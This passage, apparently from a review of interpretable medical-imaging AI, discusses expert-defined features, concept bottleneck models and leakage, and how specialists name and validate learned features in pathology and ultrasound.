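| Sliding | No sliding | "Clearly sliding" | Saw half sliding; suspicious, wanted more information |

Neither doctor accepted a wrong label without question, though Victor came close with the last clip. The label may have swayed him, or the clip may have been ambiguous. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the same clip to similar doctors with the correct label. Both doctors also doubted the first clip, even though its label was correct. This is a reason to have experts review the labels before anyone trains a detector on them.

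The doctors mentioned no new features in this study. The ordered checks that Alex laid out were:

1. Find the pleural line, using ribs and muscle as landmarks.
2. Look for independent movement. If the whole line slides, there is no pneumothorax.
3. If there is no sliding or only some, look for a lung pulse. If there is one, there is no pneumothorax.
4. Look for vertical artifacts. If there are any, there is no pneumothorax. If there are none, get more information.

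None of this rule's branches ends in "pneumothorax", so a model that followed it could rule the condition out but never diagnose it. The rule also conflicts with Alex's own judgement of the first clip, where he saw a pulse and was still suspicious. A team can catch problems like these with little effort by applying a rule to the transcripts before building anything.

### From recommendations to a working system

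Smith and colleagues recommend that the model detect the pleural line, examine several frames, weight the features by how often the doctors mentioned them, and check the features in a set order, as in a decision tree. The weighting is the weakest of these recommendations, because it would give the pleural line the highest weight even though the doctors mentioned it equally often in both kinds of clip. They mentioned it so often because they have to find it before they can judge anything else. How often experts mention a feature is therefore a better guide to where a model should look than to how it should make the diagnosis.

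The recommendations were based on two experts and were not a test of a finished model. All three researchers then joined a larger team that built one. *MobilePTX* (Hannan, Nesbit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with the same three parts as the classifier of Wen and colleagues. The system uses only two of the twelve concepts, the pleural line and its movement, and leaves out Alex's sequence of checks.

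Hannan and colleagues trained the final classifier on 47 labelled clips, 15 of them without movement. It reached 88% accuracy, and two experts reached 91% on the test clips. An existing lung-ultrasound model, Mini-COVIDNet, reached 60% with 15 clips without movement and 71% with 30. The classifier did well for so little data, but these results don't show how much the experts' concepts contributed. Mini-COVIDNet differs from it in several ways, such as examining single frames. A closer comparison model reached 57%. It apparently kept the box around the pleural line and replaced only the sparse coding, so the gain over that model came from the sparse coding. To measure the value of the doctors' advice, the researchers would need to run their own model without the box.

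The expert vocabulary also covers only the system's two ends. The detector finds the pleural line, and the classifier predicts whether the line moves. The 48 learned filters between them have no names. Hannan and colleagues tried to explain the classifier with SHAP-based maps, but these were inconsistent and looked much the same for right and wrong classifications. Their tablet app instead shows the box, coloured by the predicted class. They say the system still needs testing in clinics, with doctors using it.

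### Properties that users may need

A program can compute the sliding score $s$, but a doctor who sees "s = 1.4" in an explanation may not know whether that is a lot. Apart from the readable, understandable and meaningful features described earlier, the taxonomy of Zytek and colleagues covers several other properties:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for predicting a car's top speed |
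| Model-ready | It has the exact form the model expects | Normalised horsepower |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural for the user | "Gender: male" instead of "gender is male: true" |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that users have | "Participation" in an online course, from hours of video watched and homework attempted |
| Trackable | The user can get back to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal |
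| Simulatable | The user could recompute it | "Total miles travelled per year", but not the vaguer "yearly miles travelled" |

Developers and theorists mostly need features that are predictive and model-ready. People who use a model to make decisions, or who are affected by those decisions, are more likely to need features that refer to real things and are described in familiar words. Ethicists may need either, depending on what they are checking.

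Decision makers' needs also vary by field. Security analysts found raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, because the logs contained the web domains they had to investigate. Satellite operators wanted to know which values were real measurements and which the software had filled in. Child-welfare screeners had trouble with wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". For the sliding score, a doctor would probably want to see the clip with the tracked points marked on it.

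Zytek and colleagues did not test these properties separately, and they found little evidence elsewhere. Only one of the 106 papers they reviewed directly measured the interpretability of features in a user study.

### Turning model values back into readable ones

Developers often change features to suit the model, and Zytek and colleagues argue that explanations should reverse these changes. A common one is standardisation, which expresses a value as its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

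$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In their example, from a dataset on forest cover, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784. The values they print imply a mean of about 2,959.5 metres and a standard deviation of about 280 metres, so the reverse calculation is

$$x = \mu + \sigma z = 2959.5 + 280 \times 0.784 \approx 3179$$

Converting the standardized value $z$ back to metres loses no information. If a linear model adds $0.5z$ to its score and $z = 0.784$, the contribution is 0.392 in either unit, and a forester can read in the explanation that each extra 280 metres adds half a point.

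A second transform can replace the number with a category that is meaningful in the field, here "subalpine". A forester may find this easier to use than a statistical category such as "2525–3192 m", made by dividing the range into equal parts. But 3,123 metres is also subalpine, and the model receives 0.584 for it instead of 0.784. If the predictions for the two places differ because of elevation, an explanation that gives only the category can't show why.

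Zytek and colleagues warn that such transforms can make an explanation less faithful to the model, and that developers could use them to hide information. For example, the developer of a model that predicts reoffending could put race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". The exact value is therefore worth keeping available behind the readable one. Zytek later helped build such transforms into a program called Pyreal.

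### Concept bottleneck models

A well-defined feature may still have little influence on the prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, named features are a required step between the input and the output. The model has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first part, $g$, uses the input $x$ to estimate either the probability that each named concept is present or its strength. The second part, $f$, predicts the outcome from these estimates alone.

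*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies this to 36,369 knee X-ray data points. The first part of the model estimates ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second predicts the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) explains in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a radiologist can also correct a concept. If the model has missed bone spurs, the radiologist sets that value to "present" and the second part computes a new prediction. Such a correction is a good test of whether the model uses the concept as an expert would.

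*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) sets out three ways to train the parts:

- In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, it learns from the estimates of a first part that is already finished.
- In joint training, both parts learn together and the developer chooses how much weight to give to accurate concepts and how much to accurate predictions.

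The concepts are only as good as their labels. For a bird dataset, *Concept Bottleneck Models* cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, it labelled every crow as having black wings. This is sensible for identifying species, but the detector learns to report black wings even when a crow's wings are out of view. A more accurate name for the label would be "usually has black wings".

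### What leaks past the names

Even with good labels, the estimate for a concept can carry information that has nothing to do with its name. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this kind of leakage, in which a concept carries extra information about the outcome, as

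$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that the model's estimate of concept $i$ contains more information about the outcome $Y$ than the concept's true value does. An estimate can also leak information about other concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they had removed all the fours and fives from the data. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the model should have done no better than chance (50%), but its accuracy was 69%. The first part of the model gave each concept a probability, and a digit that looked slightly more like a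 4 got a slightly higher probability for "is a 4". These small differences helped the second part guess whether the digit was odd or even. They trained the two parts sequentially, so the first part had never seen the odd-or-even task.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present. They gave the model only two of the concepts and trained both parts jointly. The true values of two concepts determine the outcome when both are present or both are absent, but not when only one is present. This limits the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, to 0.875. The model scored 0.999, so its values for the two named concepts must have also contained information about the third. Adding an unnamed slot to the bottleneck did not reliably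 capture the missing concept.

Replacing probabilities with yes-or-no values reduces leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data. Leakage is also hard to notice because it doesn't hurt accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* therefore proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's estimates, then comparing them. If the classifier trained on the estimates does better, the estimates contain information beyond the concept labels.

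Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that can use only the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to use. With suitable training, a leaky model can stay accurate and still respond properly when an expert corrects its concepts. This is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage in a tool meant mainly for prediction.

The argument is less convincing for explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But if the second part receives only yes-or-no values, a reader can at least work out how those values led to the prediction, even a poor one. With leakage, a reader who sees "young: 0.62" can't tell how much of the 0.62 is about age.

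### Expert knowledge in both the features and the explanations

Experts can shape the explanation method as well as the features. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* by changing only the data that went into standard algorithms.

In one of their case studies, Cappuccio and colleagues predict the level of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces. They took daily counts of cases and trips in 52 provinces over 64 weeks, smoothed them, divided them into weeks and assigned each week one of four levels for disease and for mobility. Each example consists of the levels in the preceding six weeks and the number of days since the pandemic began. They chose six weeks based on domain knowledge, allowing about three for changes in mobility to show up in the case counts and three more for trends to become visible.

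The other case study classifies three-hour segments of 71 fishing vessels' routes into six types of movement, such as trawling or lying at anchor. The nine features include four speed statistics, the curvature of the route and the distance to the nearest port. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 98% accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Each stretch began an hour after the previous one, so neighbouring stretches share two hours of data. If some neighbours were split between the training and test data, the test was easier than it looks. The experts had also labelled representative examples from clusters that the researchers found using the same features, and this selection may have left out many of the hard cases.

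Cappuccio and colleagues used LORE to explain single predictions. LORE creates artificial cases similar to the one in question, runs the model on them, fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs and extracts an if-then rule from the tree. The artificial cases can be impossible, such as a vessel whose minimum speed is higher than its median speed, so they added constraints to prevent this. For COVID-19, they used the probability of moving from one level to another between weeks, which made sudden jumps rare.

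For the vessels, the constraints kept the artificial cases much closer to the original, with an average distance of 2.2 compared with 119.1 for random generation. For COVID-19, the distances hardly differed, and the randomly generated cases matched the overall distribution of the training data better than the constrained ones.

Cappuccio and colleagues expected better artificial cases to lead to better explanations, but their results did not confirm this. The explanations did get simpler. For one vessel, the decision tree shrank from 153 end points to 3 and from nine features to two. But the researchers found the rules inadequate however they generated the cases. One COVID-19 rule predicted level 3 if the level had not been 3 two weeks earlier and had not been 4 six weeks earlier. Each term is clear, but an epidemiologist can't learn from the rule why the level should now be 3. The researchers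 attribute this to LORE, which searches for the smallest set of conditions that separates the classes, without accounting for how the features depend on one another. They relied on their own judgment of the rules and left user studies for later, so some users might still find the shorter rules helpful.

### Patterns that experts don't notice

The main limit of starting from interviews is that researchers can only name what experts already notice. Zytek and colleagues warn that a model restricted to features people find meaningful can't discover unexpected patterns, some of which could be valuable to the field. The missing concept can also be basic. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a model without the concept "scales" can't reliably recognise a reptile.

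Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. If a model predicts much better from concept probabilities than from yes-or-no values, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and the team can revise it with the experts. The comparison doesn't identify the missing concept, so someone has to examine what the model has learned to find it.

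## Asking experts to name features a model has already learned

A team that starts with features a model has already learned can measure how active each feature is but has no names for them. It has to choose which features are worth naming, collect images that activate each one to different degrees, show the images to experts, and turn the experts' descriptions into names. Every step can distort the names, and the choice of images probably distorts them most.

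### Choosing which features to show

A network can have thousands of features, which may be more than an expert has time to name, so the team first finds out which ones affect the output. The bird classifier that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues studied had 4,096 features in the layer they wanted to explain. For each species, they trained a small explanation network to compress these into five new features and reproduce the classifier's score as a weighted sum of the five. They also trained it to keep few features active per image and to make the five as independent of each other as possible. When they replaced the classifier's score with the weighted sum, accuracy did not change for 11 of the 12 species and rose slightly for the green jay.

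They then kept, for each image, the smallest set $S$ of features that supplies at least 90% of the positive part of the score:

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i \;\ge\; 0.9 \sum_{i:\, w_i x_i > 0} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If four features contribute 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, the first two are enough. About two features per image passed this test.

This makes the work manageable, but the names now describe the features of the explanation network, which could compute the same scores as the classifier in a different way. The rule also drops every feature that is evidence against a species. In a model that scores clips for pneumothorax, it would drop any feature that responds to sliding, since sliding lowers the score.

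Another way to choose features is to change each one and see whether the classifier's output changes. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this for eight classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outer eye. They trained an image generator to reproduce the images while preserving the classifier's output. The generator has 5,952 internal settings, which they call attributes, and each can alter one aspect of an image. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. An attribute passed if this happened in about 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one class, and the output changed in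 a consistent direction. Between three and nine attributes passed per classifier, 42 in all.

This test directly measures an effect on the classifier. However, an attribute is part of the generator, so its name describes an image change that affects the classifier's output, not a unit inside the classifier.

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

The simplest display shows the expert the images in which a feature is most active. It can make a feature look much purer than it is. Suppose Unit 37 is active in 1,000 clips, and someone checks every one of them for a visible pleural line:

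| Activation of Unit 37 | Clips | Clips with the pleural line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (average 0.90) | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Medium (average 0.60) | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Weak (average 0.25) | 750 | 225 | 30% |

An expert who sees the top 20 clips will confidently call the unit "pleural line". Over all 1,000 clips, though, the line is visible in only 393. Weak activations matter less to the output, so it is fairer to weight each clip by its activation, but even then the clips with the line account for just 49% of the total:

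$$\frac{48(0.90)+120(0.60)+225(0.25)}{50(0.90)+200(0.60)+750(0.25)} = \frac{171.45}{352.5} \approx 0.49$$

These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described below compared the two displays on the same features, so the size of the effect in real models is unclear. Showing strong, medium and weak examples together is an easy way to guard against it.

The expert also needs to see images in which the feature is inactive. If Unit 37 does not respond at all to a clip with a bright horizontal line, for example, the expert can rule out "bright horizontal line" as a name. A black frame would not help. Researchers can find useful clips by searching for ones that activate the network's other features in much the same way as the strong examples do. They should draw the examples from many patients and more than one scanner, and hold some back to test the name later.

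Experts seem to label real images better than artificial ones. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), four pathologists labelled real tissue images and artificial ones that a program had adjusted to score as high as possible for a given class. In all 42 comparisons, the pathologists were more accurate and agreed with each other more when labelling the real images. The colours of the artificial images differ from those of real stained tissue, so the pathologists had to rely on texture and arrangement. The images represented whole classes, such as "mucus" or "muscle", so the result may not hold for single features.

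### Asking for a description

The expert should describe the pattern freely before seeing any list of terms, because a list prompts them to choose the closest term instead of saying what they see. Gustav and colleagues offered the pathologists a fixed list of classes plus "???" for uncertain cases. This suited their aim of testing whether an image was recognisable as its class, but it could not produce new names. Only a free description can capture a pattern that has no standard term, such as the tumour cells next to fat that turned out to matter in colon cancer. Afterwards, a list of cues from earlier interviews helps to make the wording consistent.

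Several techniques from cognitive task analysis carry over, with changes to the questions:

| Technique | Question to the expert | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting cases | "What do the clips on the left have that those on the right lack?" | The core of the description |
| What-if question | "If the line were just as bright but broken, would the clip still belong on the left?" | The limits of the pattern |
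| Probe for exceptions | "Which clip fits your description worst?" | A second pattern, or a narrower name |

The timeline of a critical decision interview has no use here because the expert has no past case to recall. A more basic difference is that psychologists developed these methods to find out how experts reach their own judgements, but here the model made the judgement. A doctor can say with authority that a patch shows the pleural line, but can only guess why the model responds to it.

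After the session, the researchers group descriptions that refer to the same thing and agree on a name and a short definition with the experts. The researchers also need to accept answers other than a name. If an expert answers "no recognisable pattern", the feature keeps its number. If the answer is "two different things", the feature needs two names or none, and if it is "I can see it but have no word for it", the feature needs a new term with example images. If the form has no room for these answers, experts will probably supply a plausible name anyway.

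### The interactive naming study

The bird study, from 2018, is an early attempt at this and is still unusual in reporting how much stayed unnamed. Five annotators worked through 1,502 activation maps from 691 images. For each species, the interface placed all the maps in an area for unlabelled examples. The annotators could group maps, merge and name the groups, discard maps that looked like noise, and leave others unlabelled. The interface did not show which maps came from the same feature.

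This is close to the sorting task that psychologists use with experts, but Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conducted no interviews. They asked the annotators not to create groups of only one or two images, and later removed the few that remained. They do not describe the annotators' backgrounds, and nothing suggests that the annotators were domain experts. The annotators mostly named the groups after body parts, such as "eye", "open wing" and "crown".

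For most species, the annotators left about 20–40% of the maps unnamed. Some looked like noise, for example because they highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear part of the background. Others were recognisable, but too few were alike to form a group. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that a map that looks like noise can be a useful warning about the classifier.

Nearly every image had at least one named map, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the images had names for all of them. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute this to images in which one feature dominates and the weaker ones are hard to recognise. Simple multiplication would produce much the same figure. With 2.2 maps per image and a 70% chance that any one of them has a name, the chance that all of them do is

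$$0.7^{2.2} \approx 0.46$$

An explanation that cites more features is therefore less likely to be fully readable, even when most features have names.

#### Do the names match single features?

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues checked in both directions how well the annotators' groups matched the model's features. If an annotator puts 20 maps into a group called "eye" and 15 of them come from Feature 2, the group is 75% pure. Average purity across annotators ranged from 59% for the common tern to 90% for the northern fulmar.

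The reverse measure is the share of a feature's named maps that carry its most frequent name. It ranged from 37% for the common tern to 77% for the red-winged blackbird. For the tern, any single name for a feature would have been wrong more than half the time.

Even these figures make the result look better than it was. Often only two or three features mattered for a species. With two features, at least half the maps in every group must come from one of them, so a group purity of 59% is not far above the minimum.

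The explanations in the study still work despite this problem because they use the name of each map, not of the feature behind it. But the names do not carry over to new pictures, so if Feature 2 is active in a new photograph, someone has to look at the map and decide whether it shows an eye or a wing. The annotators saw every map that passed the 90% rule, including weaker ones. If they had seen only the strongest few for each feature, they might well have given each feature one name and never noticed the mixture.

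#### How far the annotators agreed

The annotators mostly agreed on which maps to name. Maps that all five annotators named were the most common, followed by maps that none of them named. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them named.

To compare two annotators' groups, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from the other, choosing the pairs with the most maps in common. On average, 78% of the maps that both annotators had named fell into matched groups. The figure rose to 91% when one group could match several, as when one annotator's "wing" covers another's "open wing" and "body".

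Participants agreed less on the names than on the groups. Weighted by the number of maps, only 57% of the one-to-one matches had equivalent names, even with "beak" and "nose" counted as equivalent. The figure was 98% when one name only had to cover part of the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". People who sort images into much the same groups may therefore label them differently, and the researchers conclude that the exact words should not be trusted.

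The matching procedure searches for the best overlap, and the scores do not correct for chance agreement, which can be high when each species has only a few groups. The 78% figure therefore does not measure how reliable the names are.

With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88% of the black-capped vireos was just "eye". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues write that this could make a reader doubt the classifier, or lead an expert to realise that the eye is distinctive enough. Birdwatchers know that this species has white "spectacles" around its eyes, so one of them could have given the group a more precise name, which would also have explained why the classifier relies on that area.

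### A panel of specialists for medical images

Lang and colleagues' panel of specialists for chest X-rays consisted of a radiologist with 18 years' experience, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields. For the two kinds of eye image, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist.

The panel members first practised on a classifier of cats and dogs, some of whose attributes were hard to interpret. For each medical attribute in turn, they then saw five animated images in which the attribute increased and decreased, together with the changes in the classifier's output. The clinicians described what changed, and then the social scientists, who could see the clinicians' notes, added their interpretations. Everyone read all the notes and searched the literature in their own field before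 the group met to discuss the attribute. The members did not have to agree, and the researchers recorded every plausible explanation.

Animation shows the expert versions of the same eye that differ mainly in the attribute, whereas photographs of different eyes differ in many ways. But if changing the attribute alters two things at once, the expert can't tell which one the classifier responds to, and a large enough change can make the image unrealistic.

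The panel separated describing an attribute from explaining why it might matter, and different people were good at each. In the classifier for low haemoglobin, the engineers called one attribute "eye makeup". The medical expert suggested that it stood for sex, because women more often wear makeup and more often have low haemoglobin. The wider panel then noticed that only the thickness and density of black eyeliner were changing, which led to a more precise name than any clinical term list would have allowed. They also asked whether the association would hold for darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

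In another case, a classifier predicting poor blood sugar control used corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that is more common in older people. The medical experts did not know at first which way the attribute moved the prediction. They expected a thicker ring to make a prediction of poor control more likely, since control tends to worsen with age, but it had the opposite effect. Researchers who knew the dataset helped to find a likely reason. The images came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are relatively healthy. Hiding the direction at first takes little effort and is useful because experts who know the answer can usually think of a reason for it.

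The panel had time to evaluate only 15 of the 42 attributes in detail. One expert in each field had selected these 15, partly because the change was clearly visible and looked physiologically plausible. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many attributes a specialist could name in an unselected set. Lang and colleagues report that experts could not clearly describe some of the changes, but they don't give a number. Six of the paper's authors also took part in the panel sessions, so the sessions were not an independent test of the method.

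Even after a careful process, the final text can contradict itself about a feature's direction. The paper's abstract links a prediction of "abnormal" to underexposed chest X-rays, while the results link that prediction to overexposed, darker ones. Defining the feature with an example at each end, "darker, more likely abnormal" and "lighter, less likely abnormal", would have made the mistake easy to catch.

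Lang and colleagues do not mention cognitive task analysis, but they used something like two of its techniques. The animations are contrasting cases, and the panel asked many what-if questions, such as whether an association would remain if the data separated X-rays taken sitting from those taken standing. Answering these questions about the dataset requires new experiments. The panel's written prompts covered society, hospitals, equipment and patients. They did not include a search for images in which the description fails, and five examples would hardly have revealed any. The clinicians' words may also have influenced the reviewers who read them before writing their own. Having each person write a first description alone would avoid this with little extra work.

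### Pathologists and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have also begun to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) linked such features to biological structure, tissue form and technical differences between images.

In *Histoscope*, two blinded pathologists reviewed sparse autoencoder features from a model of colorectal tissue. They judged whether the panel of images for each feature was monosemantic, meaning that it showed one consistent pattern. They judged 82% of the panels to be monosemantic, including the panels for all 50 features that the open-source inspection tool, also called Histoscope, had labelled monosemantic.

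This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about consistency, and two experts can see the same pattern in a panel yet name it differently, as the bird annotators did. The result also depends on which images are in the panel. If they are the strongest examples, the true share is probably lower than 82%.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) took its feature names from annotations that specialists had already made. Gleason grading rates prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. Panels of three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of arrangement on 1,015 small tissue samples. The researchers used 812 of these samples to train a sparse autoencoder further, so that a limited set of its features could predict what fraction of the pathologists had marked a given arrangement at each spot in the tissue. They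 named a feature after an arrangement if the training selected it to help predict that arrangement.

Of the 2,048 features, 69 received one or more of six names, and the rest stayed unnamed. Twenty-four features share the name "cribriform", which describes glands with sieve-like holes, and five share the name "comedonecrosis", a form of tissue death. Most of the comedonecrosis features are also named after cords of tumour cells, because the pathologists' outlines of the two often occur together.

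The pathologists outlined tissue, and the study does not report that any of them looked at a feature, described one in their own words or compared strong examples with weak ones. None of the techniques in the table above were used. The labels had the advantage that they already existed, came from several readers and covered the whole sample, not just the spots where a feature was strongest. But the method can only assign names from the original list, and it can't tell apart two arrangements that tend to occur together. A pathologist who saw the five comedonecrosis features next to examples of cords without dead tissue might be able to say whether each feature follows the dead tissue or the cords.

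The autoencoder kept learning while the researchers assigned the names, so the training also changed the features. This method falls between the two ways of getting a named feature, because the features were learned first and the experts' categories then helped to shape them.

Few other studies have specialists name sparse features directly. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that combined sparse features with expert interpretation to describe tissue. In radiology, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a language model to describe the features. Studies that use specialists are surely rare partly because of the labour involved. At five minutes per feature, one pathologist would need about 165 hours to examine the 1,979 unnamed features in the prostate model. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept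 attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, call manual interpretation of images a bottleneck and propose to automate it.

However, a team does not have to name every feature. When Zafeiriou and colleagues switched off the named features for one cancer pattern at a time, the model lost between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that pattern. A loss near 98% means the named features cover most of what the prediction depends on. When the loss was near 49%, the model still made about half of the predictions using unnamed features, and a pathologist's time would be best spent naming the ones that support those predictions.

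## Checking that a name fits the feature

A name for a learned feature is a prediction about images that nobody has looked at yet. If "pleural line" is the right name for Unit 37, the unit should be active in new clips that show the line and inactive in clips that don't. Researchers can check a name in four ways:

- They can ask several experts independently and measure how far they agree.
- They can show examples to people who did not name the feature and test whether these people learn to recognise it.
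- They can give someone only the name and its definition, and ask in which new images the feature is active.
- They can change the named thing in an image and measure whether the feature and the model's output change too.

None of the studies below did all four for the same feature.

### Agreement between experts

The share of images on which two experts agree can be high by chance, especially if the pattern is rare and both mostly answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

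$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each expert gave the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two pathologists look for a common pattern in 100 images and a rare one in another 100:

| | Common pattern | Rare pattern |
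|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Both say no | 40 | 85 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

For the common pattern, each pathologist says "yes" to half the images, so the chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

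For the rare pattern, each says "yes" to 10 images, so the chance agreement is $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Agreement is higher for the rare pattern, but most of it comes from images in which neither pathologist saw the pattern. Of the 15 images that at least one of them marked, they agreed on only 5. Sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely, so a team that names them should report kappa as well as percentage agreement.

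Kappa requires fixed categories, so researchers who collect free descriptions must first decide which ones mean the same thing. People can agree on groups of images and still disagree on the words for them, as the bird annotators did. Even a kappa of 1 does not show that the name is right. If every clip in the panel happens to show a pleural line, two experts will both write "pleural line" for a unit that responds to any bright horizontal line.

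### The tumour-adipose feature in colon cancer

The pattern of tumour cells next to fat in colon cancer has been through more of these checks than most. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict survival for patients with stage II or III disease. They developed it on tissue slides and outcomes from 3,652 cases, without specifying which tumour patterns it should use. In two sets of new cases (1,239 and 738), its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69. Nine known features, including the tumour's stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in its risk scores.

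To find out what explained the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used a separate network, trained to identify everyday photographs that look alike, to sort 100,000 small patches of tumour images into 200 clusters. They calculated what percentage of each patient's patches fell into each cluster. These percentages explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in one validation set and 80% in the other. The percentages for just ten clusters explained 57% and 61%.

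Pathologists described these ten clusters independently. For each, they looked at the 15 patches closest to its centre, all from different patients, and filled in a form about the tumour, fat, connective tissue and immune cells. They knew nothing else about the cluster. Cluster 72 contained small groups of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells mixed with a lot of fat, and the researchers named it the "tumor-adipose feature". Its patches had the highest average risk score, 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. The percentage of a patient's patches in this cluster predicted survival almost as well as the full model, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with the model's 0.68.

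However, Cluster 72 is a group of similar-looking images that the survival model rates as high-risk, and its name describes that group rather than a unit inside the model.

#### Can other people recognise it?

Two pathologists and three non-pathologists took the recognition test. They first studied 50 patches from the cluster, half of them the most typical and half chosen at random. They then practised on 50 more patches, with the clustering algorithm's answers as feedback. The test had 200 new, randomly chosen patches, 100 from the cluster and 100 from elsewhere in the tumours.

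The two pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three others on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. So recognising the pattern apparently did not take the medical training that was needed to describe it. All five co-wrote the paper, though, and people who had never worked on the project might do worse.

The two pathologists gave the same answer on 93.5% of the patches, so they agreed with each other more than either agreed with the algorithm. The three percentages imply that they disagreed on 13 patches and were both wrong on 16. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on only two or three. They probably shared an idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster, and reviewing those 16 patches with them might lead to a better definition.

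Half of the test patches came from the cluster, a far higher share than a pathologist would see in practice. Suppose the feature is present in 5% of patches and a pathologist is right 87% of the time, whether or not the feature is present. In 1,000 patches, the pathologist would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 124, so only about a quarter of the marked patches would contain the feature.

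#### Scoring whole cases

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested whether the feature was useful when pathologists identified it without a computer. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years' experience in gastrointestinal pathology studied the original example patches, then practised together on cases from their own hospital in Monza, Italy. They then examined glass slides from 258 patients under a microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored the feature as absent, present in one area, present in several areas, or widespread.

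They agreed on 72% of the cases across the four scores. For "widespread" against everything else, they agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.69. The rare pattern in the worked example had the same percentage agreement, but kappa is higher here because the feature was widespread in about a quarter of the patients, which lowered chance agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with signs that pathologists already use. Published kappas for lymphovascular invasion, in which tumour cells have entered small vessels, are 0.23 to 0.28 with standard staining. For tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge, they range from 0.41 to 0.93. Requiring near-perfect agreement before accepting a new name would therefore set a stricter standard than the one applied to established names in medicine.

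The scores also predicted outcome. A hazard ratio compares death rates, so a ratio of 2 means that patients in one group die at twice the rate of those in the comparison group. Compared with patients without the feature, and after adjusting for stage, the ratios and their 95% confidence intervals were:

| Score | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One area | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
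| Several areas | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

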